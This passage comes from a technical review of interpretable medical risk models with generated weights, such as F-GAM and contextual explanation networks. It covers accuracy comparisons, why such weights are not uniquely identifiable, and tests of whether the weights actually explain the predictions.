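F-GAM's lead over deep embedding logistic regression is the best-supported result in the study, but it may not be due to the generated weights. F-GAM also has a baseline term, w_0(s), that lets all the static attributes interact freely. In the fixed-weight model, each static attribute has its own curve, so age and kidney disease cannot interact. This difference could raise accuracy even if every patient had the same heart-rate weight.

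An ablation removes one part of a model at a time to measure what that part contributes. An ablation here would require two intermediate models. In the table, g_l is a separate curve for static attribute l.

| Static attributes | Weights on signals | Log-odds | AUROC for kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate curves | Fixed | b + sum of g_l(s_l) + sum of f_t(x_t) | 0.800 |
| Free to interact | Fixed | w_0(s) + sum of f_t(x_t) | Not reported |
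| Separate curves | Generated | b + sum of g_l(s_l) + sum of w_t(s) f_t(x_t) | Not reported |
| Free to interact | Generated | w_0(s) + sum of w_t(s) f_t(x_t) | 0.824 |

If the second model scored 0.822, the flexible baseline would account for almost the whole gain, and the generated weights would add only 0.002. If it scored 0.802, the generated weights would account for most of the gain. The third model is useful because each part could achieve most of the gain alone, in which case the order of removal would determine which one seemed important.

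The baseline plausibly contributes a lot to accuracy. The static attributes include type of surgery, chronic kidney disease, a general score of fitness for surgery and the creatinine level before the operation. They probably carry much of the information about who will develop kidney injury, and a model that combines them better could be more accurate without using any signal differently.

A convincing ablation would train all four models with equal tuning effort, on several random splits and from several starting values, and compare them on the same test patients. It should report cross-entropy loss as well as AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients and can miss an improvement in the predicted probabilities. Boosted trees could provide an independent check, because some versions let the modeller specify which inputs may interact. Comparing a model that allows interactions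 only among static attributes with one that also allows them between static attributes and signals would show how much modulation there is to learn.

Eisenberg and colleagues report a related ablation of TICL3, which adds a correction fitted to similar training cases to a shared linear model. On ten datasets, the shared model alone classified 76.1% of cases correctly, and the full method 89.9%. Adapting the model to each case therefore gives a large gain, but its source is ambiguous, as with F-GAM, because the correction changes both the coefficients and the intercept, which serves as the baseline term.

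Another version in the same ablation drops the shared model and uses only the linear model fitted to similar cases. It was slightly more accurate, at 90.2%, but for 32% of the cases examined, every feature contributed zero to the score of the predicted class. In those cases, the whole score came from the intercept, which resulted from the method's choice of similar rows. High accuracy in a model with generated weights is therefore weak evidence that its predictions depend on those weights.

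### Earlier results for related models

CENs provide some of the earliest evidence that generating weights need not reduce accuracy. Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared five models on the Ugandan poverty data, including a CEN in which satellite images set the weights on survey answers. Logistic regression on the survey answers classified 75.7% of household clusters correctly, with an AUROC of 0.822. An ordinary neural network given both the images and the answers had a higher accuracy, 77.4%, but a lower AUROC, 0.787. The CEN reached 81.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.842, and a mixture of experts reached 77.9% and 0.854.

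The CEN and the mixture of experts therefore each do better on one measure. With 142 test clusters, the CEN's accuracy has a margin of error of more than six percentage points, and its lead over the mixture is about five clusters. The CEN and the ordinary network both had the images and the answers, but the CEN could use the images only to choose among linear models. With 500 training clusters, that restriction may have helped the CEN.

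The survival tests are larger and closer to clinical use. SUPPORT2 contains 9,105 seriously ill patients, and the PhysioNet 2012 data contain 4,000 patients in intensive care. Al-Shedivat and colleagues measured how often a model correctly predicted whether a patient would still be alive at the times by which 25%, 50% and 75% of patients had died or left the study. They also measured the relative error in the predicted time of death. The linear model and the CEN use readable attributes, while the black-box version applies the same kind of survival model to features hidden inside a network.

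| Data | Model | Correct at 25% | Correct at 50% | Correct at 75% | Error in time of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT2 | Linear | 84.4% | 89.3% | 79.2% | 0.59 |
| SUPPORT2 | Black box | 87.7% | 89.6% | 80.1% | 0.62 |
| SUPPORT2 | CEN | 85.5% | 90.8% | 81.9% | 0.56 |
| PhysioNet | Linear | 93.2% | 85.1% | 65.6% | 0.14 |
| PhysioNet | Black box | 93.9% | 86.3% | 68.1% | 0.11 |
| PhysioNet | CEN | 94.8% | 87.5% | 70.1% | 0.09 |

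The CEN beats the black box on seven of the eight measures, mostly by one or two percentage points. The scores are averages over five splits of the data, and their reported variation is smaller than the differences between the models. The SUPPORT2 inputs include the number of days until discharge and whether the patient was in a coma or on a ventilator in the second month, so the SUPPORT2 figures do not show how well anyone could forecast death when a patient entered the study. The comparison is still fair because all the models had this later information.

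The restriction was also weaker on SUPPORT2 and PhysioNet than in F-GAM, because the network that set the weights had access to all the inputs, whereas F-GAM's weight network has no access to the signals. On SUPPORT2, the same 50 variables served as both context and attributes, so any variable could change the weight of any other. On PhysioNet, the context was a 48-hour record of 37 measurements, and the weights applied to the last value of each.

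Mesomorphic networks are equally flexible, and their accuracy is close to that of black-box models. Kadra and colleagues tuned most of the methods separately on each of 35 datasets, with up to 100 trials or one day of computing, and compared their average ranks. They found no significant difference between mesomorphic networks, CatBoost and a black-box network of the same design and size.

Their detailed results at default settings are less even. CatBoost has the higher AUROC on 24 datasets and the mesomorphic network on seven, with four ties to three decimal places. A simple sign test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.003. The test that Kadra and colleagues used compares many methods at once and requires a larger difference in ranks to reach significance. The matching black-box network also has a higher AUROC than the mesomorphic network on 20 datasets and a lower one on eight,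 though the lead is usually less than 0.01. Readable weights seem to reduce accuracy slightly here.

Mesomorphic networks significantly outperformed neural additive models, but the comparison was unfair to the additive models, which were apparently not tuned. The additive models' scores are identical in the default and tuned results, and the published search settings do not include these models. On a dataset of truck failures, the neural additive model scored 0.558 and logistic regression scored 0.974. An additive model can reproduce a logistic regression by making every curve a straight line, so a gap this large suggests failed training rather than a limitation of additive models.

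### Results from 2026

TICL3 provides more recent evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when its prediction is a readable sum. The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, which did not exist when F-GAM and the first CENs appeared. Eisenberg and colleagues used one of them, TabICLv2, both to guide TICL3 and as a competitor. Across 386 evaluations from four collections of datasets, TICL3's accuracy was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than TabICLv2's. TICL3 was more accurate than CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations.

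| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (black box) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL3 (weights set for each case) | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost (black box) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Neural additive model | 82.7% | 85.9% | 77.4% | 80.8% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

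The explainable boosting machine, used here without interactions, builds one curve per input from boosted trees. It closes about nine tenths of the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost on CC-18, two thirds on TALENT, and nearly all or all of it on the other two benchmarks. On typical tabular data, most of the gain therefore comes from replacing straight lines with curves, and a smaller part comes from interactions. On some individual datasets, interactions matter far more than they do on average.

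The gap was wider for numerical outcomes. On 119 regression datasets, the error was 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.515 for TICL3, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.601 for the explainable boosting machine.

Several choices by Eisenberg and colleagues favoured the foundation models and TICL3. They limited every training set to 1,600 rows, and tabular foundation models are particularly strong on small tables. They did not tune any method, and ran CatBoost with 300 trees of fixed depth. CatBoost might do better with full tuning and tens of thousands of rows. A random 1,600 patients from the St Louis data would include only about 98 with kidney injury. They also used simple accuracy, which is a poor measure for rare complications because a model that predicts "no kidney injury" for every St Louis patient is right 93.9% of the time.

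The gap between additive and black-box models is similarly narrow on hospital data. On intensive-care records from Boston, additive models made from boosted trees have an AUROC within about one percentage point of that of ordinary boosted trees when predicting death or a long stay. How the inputs are summarized can affect accuracy more than which of the two kinds of model is used. These additive models have fixed weights, so the results suggest that generated weights may add little accuracy.

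### When the restrictions help and when they hurt

A model's error on new patients has two avoidable parts. One comes from patterns the model cannot represent, and more data does not remove it. The other comes from fitting noise, and it shrinks as the data grow. Restricting the model usually increases the first part and reduces the second.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restricted model has an avoidable loss of 0.004 + 30/n after training on n patients, and a flexible model has 150/n. With 10,900 patients, about the size of the respiratory-failure training set, the restricted model has the lower loss (0.0068 versus 0.0138). With 74,800 patients, the size of the kidney-injury training set, the flexible model does (0.0020 versus 0.0044). The losses are equal at 30,000 patients. For rare complications, the number of affected patients matters more than the total, so the losses become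 equal at a larger total.

Small datasets tend to favour simple models. On Kadra and colleagues' dataset of 748 blood donors, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.749 and the neural additive model 0.738 at default settings, while CatBoost had 0.709 and the random forest 0.666. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained CENs on small fractions of a set of handwritten digits and a set of film reviews, the CENs needed far fewer examples than ordinary networks to come close to their best accuracy.

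F-GAM should help most when a static attribute changes how strongly signals matter but the signals' effects still add together. One of Eisenberg and colleagues' artificial tests has this structure. A gate variable chooses between two rules, each of which is a sum of curves of four other variables. If the gate were a static attribute, F-GAM could represent the whole pattern by giving the current rule's four curves a weight of 1 and the other four a weight of 0. The explainable boosting machine, which uses the same curves for every case, was right 69.0% of the time, while TICL3, which adapts to each case, was right 78.7% of the time. The test did not include F-GAM.

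In two other tests, one of the rules is the product of two variables. F-GAM could not represent this rule if both variables were signals. TICL3's lead over the explainable boosting machine was smaller in these tests, at 2.7 and 2.2 percentage points. This may be because a linear model fitted to similar cases can only approximate a product, but these outcomes may also be harder for any method to predict.

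Real data can contain many interactions between signals, since 90 signals form 4,005 pairs. On the nursery-school data, where interactions dominate, additive models leave them out and score six or seven percentage points below a random forest. On kidney injury, the random forest and F-GAM nearly tie, which suggests that interactions between signals matter much less there but does not rule them out. The random forest may find some interactions that F-GAM misses and still fit the smooth curves less well.

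F-GAM is also likely to be weak on long sequences, because it receives only summaries of them. On the PhysioNet data, the linear survival model, which used only the last value of each measurement, was right for 65.6% of patients at the latest of the three times. The CEN, which set its weights from the 48-hour record, was right for 70.1%. A weight network restricted to age, sex and chronic disease could not have made that gain.

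A hospital could measure both losses of accuracy on its own data. Well-tuned boosted trees on the same summaries would show whether interactions between signals are worth modelling, and a sequence model on the full record would show how much accuracy the summaries lose. If neither clearly beats F-GAM on the same test patients, the hospital would lose little accuracy by using the readable model.

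## What a generated weight does and does not tell

Training compares only F-GAM's total log-odds with the outcomes, and many combinations of weights, curves and baseline terms add up to the same total. A hospital that chooses F-GAM because it is readable therefore can't assume that a weight of 1.5 on heart rate is a fact about the patient.

### Three changes that leave every prediction the same

A modeller can alter a trained F-GAM in any of these ways without altering a single prediction:

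- Rescaling: multiply w_t by a positive number c and divide f_t by c. The product is the same, because (c w_t)(f_t / c) = w_t f_t.
- Flipping: reverse the signs of both w_t and f_t. The two minus signs cancel.
- Shifting: subtract a constant a from f_t and add a w_t(s) to w_0(s). The log-odds stay the same, because w_t(s) [f_t(x_t) − a] + [w_0(s) + a w_t(s)] = w_t(s) f_t(x_t) + w_0(s).

Training could end at any of these versions. Rescaling and flipping change only the parameters in the last layers of the weight network and the curve's own network. A shift requires the baseline network to add a multiple of w_t(s), which it can do because it starts from the same intermediate list h(s) as the weights.

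Weight decay does select one scale, but for a reason unrelated to patients. It usually penalises the sum of squared parameters. If A² and B² are those sums for the two last layers, rescaling the layers by c and 1/c changes their penalty to c²A² + B²/c², which is smallest when c² = B/A. The selected scale therefore depends on how the networks are built. Flipping the signs of the parameters leaves their squares the same, so it doesn't change the penalty.

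Shifting matters most in practice because it changes the contributions a doctor would see. The two invented patients from earlier have heart-rate weights of 1.5 and 0.4. Their shared curve has height 0.6 at 110 beats per minute, and every other signal contributes zero. Shifting with a = 0.5 lowers that height to 0.1.

| Patient | Version | Heart-rate contribution at 110 | Baseline term | Log-odds | Risk from the baseline term alone |
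|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Original | 0.90 | −1.80 | −0.90 | 14.2% |
| Ill | Shifted | 0.15 | −1.05 | −0.90 | 25.9% |
| Healthy | Original | 0.24 | −3.50 | −3.26 | 2.9% |
| Healthy | Shifted | 0.04 | −3.30 | −3.26 | 3.6% |

With a = 0.7, the ill patient's contribution would be −0.15, which would make a fast heart rate appear to lower her risk. Her predicted risk is 28.9% in all three versions.

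If low blood pressure also adds 0.5 to her log-odds, heart rate is the largest contributor in the original version, but blood pressure is the largest in the shifted version. Cui and colleagues state that the signals with the highest current values of w_t(s) f_t(x_t) contribute most to a high-risk prediction. They describe no constraint on the heights of the curves, so this ranking depends partly on the height at which each curve ended up after training.

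Ordinary additive models have a milder form of the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that one can add a constant to one curve and subtract it from another. That constant is the same for every patient, so a single intercept can absorb it. In F-GAM, the amount shifted differs between patients, so the shift also changes how their baselines compare. In the table, the gap between the two baseline terms grows from 1.70 to 2.25.

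### What survives the changes

| Quantity | Rescaling | Flipping | Shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a signal | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Contribution of a signal | Same | Same | Changes |
| Baseline term | Same | Same | Changes |
| One patient's weight on one signal, relative to another signal | Changes | Changes | Same |
| One patient's change in contribution between two values of a signal | Same | Same | Same |
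| Ratio of two patients' weights on one signal | Same | Same | Same |

When the ill patient's heart rate goes from 100 to 110, her log-odds rise by 0.75 in both versions, because the curve rises by 0.5 in each, from 0.1 to 0.6 in the unshifted version and from −0.4 to 0.1 in the shifted one. Her weight is 3.75 times the healthy patient's in every version. If two patients had weights of opposite sign, the signs would also stay opposite in every version, and the signal would work in opposite directions for them. A negative weight on its own can't be interpreted without the curve.

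Raw weights on different signals are not comparable, because each signal has its own c. Suppose a patient has a weight of 1.5 on heart rate and 0.9 on mean blood pressure. Doubling every patient's blood-pressure weight and halving the blood-pressure curve leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it raises this patient's blood-pressure weight to 1.8, above her heart-rate weight.

If two F-GAMs agree on every possible combination of inputs, there are no further ambiguities of this kind. When signal t moves from a reference value r to x and everything else about a patient stays fixed, the log-odds change by w_t(s) [f_t(x) − f_t(r)]. The two models must agree on this change for every s and x. Unless it is always zero, the product determines both w_t(s) and f_t(x) − f_t(r) up to a constant multiplier, positive or negative. However, real data do not contain every combination of inputs, and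 other ambiguities may remain when signals are correlated.

### Fixing the scale and the reference

The same ambiguity arises in a statistical model whose only context is time. *Estimation and Model Identification of Locally Stationary Varying-Coefficient Additive Models* (Hu, Huang and You, 2016) writes the expected outcome as α_0(u) + sum over k of α_k(u) β_k(x_k), where u is time rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is F-GAM's formula with u in place of the static attributes. The paper fixes the scale by requiring the average of α_k(u)² over time to equal 1, and fixes the reference point by requiring β_k(0) to equal 0. The signs of α_k and β_k can still flip together, so a full convention needs one more rule, such as a positive average weight.

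Hu and colleagues also show how to identify which terms need a varying weight. One penalty pushes each α_k towards a constant, and another pushes each β_k towards a straight line. They prove that the procedure sorts the terms correctly with probability approaching 1 as the series gets longer. A similar procedure could show that some signals in F-GAM need only a fixed weight, although F-GAM's context contains about fifty attributes and the spline method is designed for only one.

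A modeller can impose a convention on F-GAM after training by standardising each signal's curve, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Let m_t and d_t be the mean and standard deviation of f_t over the training patients. The curve becomes (f_t − m_t)/d_t, the weight becomes d_t w_t(s), and the baseline term gains m_t w_t(s) for each signal. A weight of 1.5 then means that a difference of one standard deviation in the curve's value changes the patient's log-odds by 1.5.

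Weights on different signals then share a scale, but they can still be misleading. If only a few patients receive a drug, its curve hardly varies across the training data, so its rescaled weight can be small even if the drug greatly changes the predictions for those patients.

Doctors might find a clinical reference easier to use. With 100 beats per minute as the reference, the ill patient's heart-rate contribution at 110 is 0.75, and her baseline term becomes −1.8 + 1.5 × 0.1 = −1.65. If every signal has a stated reference, the baseline term w_0(s) is the log-odds the model would give this patient with all signals at their references, which here corresponds to a risk of 16.1%. Ranking the contributions then orders the signals by how much each one's departure from its reference changes the log-odds. The order still depends on the references, but readers can see and question them.

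Eisenberg and colleagues, for example, state the reference for TICL3, which fits a linear model for each case. They measure each contribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its training mean. The baseline is the score when every feature is at its training mean, and it differs between cases because the coefficients do.

### Centred inputs and uncentred curves

Cui and colleagues interpret w_0(s) as the risk before surgery. This requires the curves to be near zero at ordinary values, but they mention only centring the inputs. Centring is enough in a linear model, because if x is heart rate minus its average, the term w x is zero at an average heart rate. A learned curve may not be zero there, because the network contains constants. For example, a curve that is zero up to 10 beats below the average and then rises by 0.04 per beat equals 0.4 at the average.

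A curve that is zero at the average input can still have a non-zero average over the patients. If f(x) = x²/100 and x is centred heart rate with a standard deviation of 10, then f(0) = 0 but the average of f over the patients is 1. A modeller therefore has to choose whether the curve should be zero at a particular value or have an average of zero, and apply that constraint to the curve itself.

Van Ness and Udell's dnamite package, like Agarwal and colleagues' neural additive models, gives each curve a zero average and moves the means into the intercept. In F-GAM, each mean has to be multiplied by the patient's weight before it is added to the intercept w_0(s). *Functional Additive Mixed Models* (2012) deals with a related problem in models whose outcome is a curve over time. Effects in those models have to average zero at each time point, because a single constraint over all time points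 gives neither a unique model nor readable effects. F-GAM's static attributes s correspond to the time points, but centering is easier because each curve is multiplied by a weight that depends only on s. If f_t averages zero over a fixed reference population, so does w_t(s) f_t for every s.

Centring the curves does not turn w_0(s) into the risk before surgery. Ill patients may typically have faster heart rates than the reference population, so their contributions would not average zero. Even if they did, the sigmoid is nonlinear, so applying it to the average score does not generally give the average risk. Suppose the ill patient has a centred baseline term of −1.65, and the signals will add either 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. Her risk will then be either 46.3% or 4.1%, so her risk before surgery is the average, 25.2%, while the baseline term alone gives 16.1%. A hospital that wants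 the risk before surgery should train a separate model on the static attributes.

### Purifying interactions

The shift also makes it harder to separate a signal's general effect from its interaction with the static attributes. The functional ANOVA decomposition separates them by splitting a function into a constant, main effects of single inputs, interactions of pairs, and so on. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define a pure interaction as the variation in the outcome that no smaller set of inputs can explain.

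Their simplest example has two yes-or-no inputs, such as kidney disease and a fast heart rate. Suppose a score is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. When all four combinations are equally common, this score has main effects as well as an interaction, although it looks like a pure interaction. It is the sum of a constant of 0.25, a main effect for each input of 0.25 if present and −0.25 if absent, and an interaction of 0.25 when the inputs match and −0.25 when they differ. A score that is 1 if at least one input is present has the same main effects and the same interaction with its sign reversed.

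To purify an interaction table, their algorithm subtracts the average of each row and adds it to the row variable's main effect. It does the same for columns and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the averages of the main effects into the constant, leaving the model's predictions unchanged. The algorithm converges quickly, and takes a single pass if all combinations have equal weight.

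For F-GAM the result is a short formula, as long as the static attributes and the signal are independent. Write w̄ and f̄ for the averages of w_t and f_t. Then

w_t f_t = (w_t − w̄)(f_t − f̄) + w̄ (f_t − f̄) + f̄ (w_t − w̄) + w̄ f̄

The first part is the pure interaction, the second is the signal's main effect, the third belongs with the baseline term, and the fourth is a constant. Suppose half the patients have a heart-rate weight of 1.5 and half have 0.4, and that heart rates of 100 and 110 are equally common. Then w̄ is 0.95 and f̄ is 0.35, and the ill patient's contribution of 0.9 at 110 splits into 0.1375, 0.2375, 0.1925 and 0.3325. Rescaling, flipping and shifting do not change the first two numbers.

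The formula also measures how strongly the static attributes modulate a signal. Under the same independence assumption, the interaction accounts for a share V/(V + w̄²) of the variance that the signal produces, where V is the variance of the weights and w̄ is their mean. In the example, this share is 25%. If it were near zero, a fixed weight would do almost as well for that signal.

These numbers depend on the mix of patients. If nine patients in ten have the lower weight, w̄ falls to 0.51. The main effect at 110 is then 0.1275 and the ill patient's interaction is 0.2475, although the model is the same. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) states the general rule that the decomposition is unique for a given input distribution but changes with that distribution.

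Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice of distribution can matter in practice. They trained additive models with pairwise interactions to predict deaths in intensive care. The curve for blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that the kidneys remove) had different shapes near a value of 50 depending on the distribution. The curve for age barely changed in a model designed to fit main effects first. In a model of Californian house prices, the plot of latitude against longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean before purification. Purification removed this artefact, which came from the main effects of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

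Centring the inputs is no substitute for purification. X_1 + X_2 + X_1 X_2 equals (X_1 + 1)(X_2 + 1) − 1, so the same function can be written as two main effects plus an interaction or, apart from a constant, as an interaction alone. Lengerich and colleagues show that if the two inputs are correlated, giving both inputs and their product an average of zero still leaves more than one way to split the function, with very different main effects. In surgical data, ill patients tend to have different signals, so the short formula above would be only approximate.

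Newer models build the constraints into training, as in Park and colleagues' network, which permits only one decomposition. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) extends the approach to interactions of three or more inputs and adds estimates of uncertainty. *SCAN* (2026) selects and estimates such interactions together, without first listing all the candidates. This could help with F-GAM, where each weight can depend on many attributes at once. A full decomposition would separate the part of the heart-rate interaction that involves age alone from the part that involves age and kidney disease together.

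### When a weight is not a slope

In F-GAM, a patient's weight on heart rate stays the same when her heart rate changes. The slope of her log-odds is therefore w_t(s) f_t'(x_t), where f_t' is the slope of the shared curve, and doubling the weight doubles the slope everywhere. This relation fails if the weight network also sees the signal. For a single feature x with weight w(x), the product rule gives

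d/dx [w(x) x] = w(x) + x w'(x)

Suppose w(x) = x, so that the term w(x)x is x². At x = 2 the weight is 2 but the slope is 4. Raising x by 0.1 takes the term from 4 to 4.41, whereas it would reach only 4.2 if the weight stayed at 2. With several features, the slope for one of them also includes the changes it causes in the intercept and in all the other weights.

Mesomorphic networks have this problem because they generate weights from the same features that the weights multiply. Kadra and colleagues report that a linear model generated for one case also classifies most neighbouring cases correctly. In a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the model generated for one point correctly classified 84% of its 10 nearest neighbours and 77% of its 200 nearest. This suggests that the weights often change slowly, but correct classification is a weak test of slopes.

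A generated weight can differ greatly from the slope even when the true relation is linear. Hammer and colleagues give the example y = x_1 + 3x_2 at the point (2, 4), where y is 14. A mesomorphic network can output weights of 1 and 3 or weights of 7 and 0, and both give the correct prediction. If it sets the first weight to y/x_1 and the second to 0 at every point, its predictions are all correct even though it assigns no effect to x_2.

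They also trained networks on 2,000 artificial cases of y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2 with a little noise, and compared the weights with the true slopes at one test point.

| | Test error | Weight on x_1 | Weight on x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.0100 | 0.667 | 0.905 |
| Mesomorphic network | 0.0115 | −0.005 | 0.009 |
| With a penalty tying weights to local changes | 0.0118 | 0.656 | 0.913 |

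The intercept accounted for nearly the whole prediction, and this could not be seen from the test error. This result is for one point in one training run. With a different underlying network, the unpenalised weights were 0.488 and 0.702, which are much less misleading, although the predictions were worse. In a larger test with ten training runs per dataset, the penalty reduced the error in the slopes on data with sudden jumps from 3.95 to 0.13, on a measure scaled to the size of the change, but it did not consistently improve the ranking of features by importance.

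F-GAM avoids the problem because its weights and baseline term cannot depend on the signals, although its predictions can still depend mostly on the static attributes. This makes only the signals' effects easy to read. Age can change every weight, so no single weight describes the effect of age. If a modeller added recent heart rate to the weight network's inputs, heart rate would no longer have a simple slope either.

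### Correlated signals

Cui and colleagues' plots show how the prediction changes when one signal changes and all the others stay constant. Many of F-GAM's inputs cannot change alone. If a patient's maximum heart rate goes from 105 to 115 beats per minute, the fraction of surgery spent above 110 also rises above zero, and the mean probably rises too. The prediction then changes by the sum of several terms, and the plot for maximum heart rate shows only one of them.

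Such overlaps also leave the weights themselves uncertain. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the curves for mean and systolic blood pressure have the same height g for every patient in the data. The two terms together are then

w_1(s) g + w_2(s) g = [w_1(s) + δ(s)] g + [w_2(s) − δ(s)] g

for any function δ(s). Weights of 1.5 and 0, of 0.75 and 0.75, or of 2.5 and −1 all give the same prediction. And because δ can differ between patients, the ratio of two patients' weights on mean pressure is no longer fixed. One version of the model could put all the weight on mean pressure for ill patients and on systolic pressure for healthy ones, and another could do the reverse. An ordinary additive model has less freedom, since any exchange between its curves is the same for everyone.

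Statisticians call this kind of redundancy concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the existence of a set of curves, not all zero, that adds up to zero or a constant for every case in the data. Adding those curves to a fitted model leaves its fit unchanged, once the intercept is adjusted for any constant. Concurvity can occur even when the inputs are uncorrelated. If X_1 is symmetric around zero and X_2 is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, but a V-shaped curve for X_1 reproduces X_2 exactly. On data of this kind, a neural additive model learned contributions with a correlation of 0.92. Checking the correlations between raw signals can therefore miss concurvity.

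Siems and colleagues trained the same neural additive model on Californian house prices 60 times with different random starting values. They measured a feature's importance by the average distance of its curve from the curve's mean. The importance of median income, which has little correlation with the other features, was stable across runs, while the importance of correlated features, such as latitude and longitude or the numbers of bedrooms and households, varied much more. The contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, so each feature looked more important than it was.

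They then added a penalty on the average absolute correlation between pairs of contributions. This made the importances more consistent overall but raised the test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. For closely correlated pairs, however, the penalised model tended to rely on one feature in some runs and the other in the rest, so a clear result from one run might not hold in the next. Zhang and colleagues add that the penalty removes only linear correlation. In their artificial example, where the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the penalised contributions still depended on each other nonlinearly.

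Fitted curves can still be stable when inputs overlap little. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compares four ways of fitting an additive model to the same benchmark data. The resulting curves agreed closely, although one method builds them from flat steps instead of using a neural network. The paper concludes that if two independent methods disagree about a curve where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished converging. This rule would fail under strong concurvity, because both methods could have converged to different but equally good curves.

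F-GAM's surgical data probably belong with the less stable cases, because many of the inputs summarize the same few signals. Cui and colleagues do not report how much the weights or curves vary between training runs. Retraining the model on several splits of the data would easily show this, and dnamite does so by default to put error ranges on its curves. The runs would need a common scale, sign and reference before being compared or averaged. Otherwise, a run with a weight of 1.5 and its mirror image with −1.5 would average to zero, even though both make the same predictions.

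Lobet and Chiaromonte similarly point out that when features are correlated, several post-hoc explanations, such as those from LIME and SHAP, can fit a model's behaviour equally well. F-GAM's contributions are exact for the trained model, but training selects that model from others that are equally good, and the doctor cannot see that choice. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several well-fitting models instead of one. A simpler safeguard is to add up the contributions of the overlapping blood pressure signals and show only the total. In the extreme case above, the two weights could take almost any values, but their total was always 1.5.

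## Testing whether the weights explain the prediction

Generated weights have one clear advantage over post-hoc explanations because the model uses them to compute the prediction, while LIME and SHAP only estimate each feature's importance afterwards. Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that there may be nothing to estimate, because most black boxes never compute a separate score for each input. In F-GAM, a heart-rate contribution of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the log-odds, but this doesn't show that heart rate supplied the information behind the prediction.

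### Explanations built on noise

Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared CENs with LIME on handwritten digits and film reviews. They kept a clean copy of each case as the context and added random noise to the features used in the explanation. An ordinary network classified the cases from the clean copies alone, so the noise did not affect its accuracy. LIME then fitted linear models of the noisy features to the network's output. These models still reproduced the network's decisions almost perfectly, even when the features were essentially pure noise.

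The CEN received the clean copy too, but it had to apply its generated weights to the noisy features, and its error rose with the noise. Removing features at random also made the CEN less accurate, while LIME still fitted explanations to the remaining features. The comparison is a little unfair to LIME, since few people would explain a network using features it never received. Still, it shows that an explanation can fit a black box closely without being meaningful.

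A CEN could be accurate without a meaningful signal in the features, because the constant in its linear models, like the weights, comes from the context. The CEN could classify a case from the clean copy, put the answer into the constant and ignore the noisy features. Training did not produce this solution in the two tasks, but the design allows it, so Al-Shedivat and colleagues go too far when they conclude that high accuracy indicates a meaningful signal in the features.

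### When LIME recovers the weights

By a theorem of Al-Shedivat and colleagues, LIME should recover the weights of a CEN with linear explanations if those weights change smoothly with the context and LIME samples close to the case. The published bound is weak because it guarantees only that the probability of an error larger than t approaches zero as t grows.

Suppose the log-odds are w(c) x, with w(c) = c, and a patient has c = 2 and x = 2, so her weight is 2. LIME samples all four combinations of c and x at 1.9 and 2.1. The average log-odds are 3.8 when x is 1.9 and 4.2 when x is 2.1, so the fitted slope is 0.4/0.2 = 2, which equals the weight. The changes in c cancel because they are the same at both values of x.

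The proof assumes that LIME varies the context and the features independently, which is impossible if they are the same variables. LIME can then sample only the pairs (1.9, 1.9) and (2.1, 2.1), where the log-odds are 3.61 and 4.41. The fitted slope is 4, which is the slope of the log-odds rather than the weight. The theorem therefore does not cover mesomorphic networks or the SUPPORT2 CEN, which use the same variables as context and features. F-GAM uses separate variables for context and signals, so LIME would recover the weight times the slope of the signal's curve.

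The theorem applies to any smoothly varying weights, including weights that ignore the information in the features, so agreement with LIME is not evidence that the weights are meaningful.

### Weights that encode the answer

If the context alone predicts the outcome well, a CEN can predict the outcome from the context and output one list of weights for each class. The weights then already encode the prediction, and multiplying them by the features adds nothing to it.

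The weights can fail to explain a prediction even when the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. Al-Shedivat and colleagues show this with artificial points in three dimensions. The vertical coordinate is the context, the two horizontal coordinates are the features, and the context alone separates the two classes perfectly. They trained a contextual explanation network (CEN) with a dictionary of two linear models. The CEN used one model only for points of one class and the other only for points of the other class, and neither model described how the features differ between the classes.

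L2X, a related method, trains two networks together. A selector picks a few features of each case, and a predictor classifies the case from those features. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) allowed the selector only one pixel per image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still classified 96.0% of the images correctly. The value of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode.

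Jethani and colleagues also prove that this can be the best solution to the training problem. The optimum never uses more than one feature per case if the inputs fully determine the outcome, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises the number of selected features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) calls this behaviour label leakage. It also defines feature leakage, in which the selection reveals the values of features left out. A list of ninety generated weights could carry much more hidden information than the position of one pixel.

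Jethani and colleagues identify another problem, which is that an explanation can omit a variable that only determines which rule applies. In their example, patients with chest pain are tested for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. The best guide to the risk of death might be a heart scan if troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A jointly trained selector could pick the scan or the X-ray and never list troponin, although troponin matters for every patient. Static attributes have the same role in F-GAM. Kidney disease might triple a patient's heart-rate weight, but the sum has no term for kidney disease.

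### Penalising weights that give the answer away

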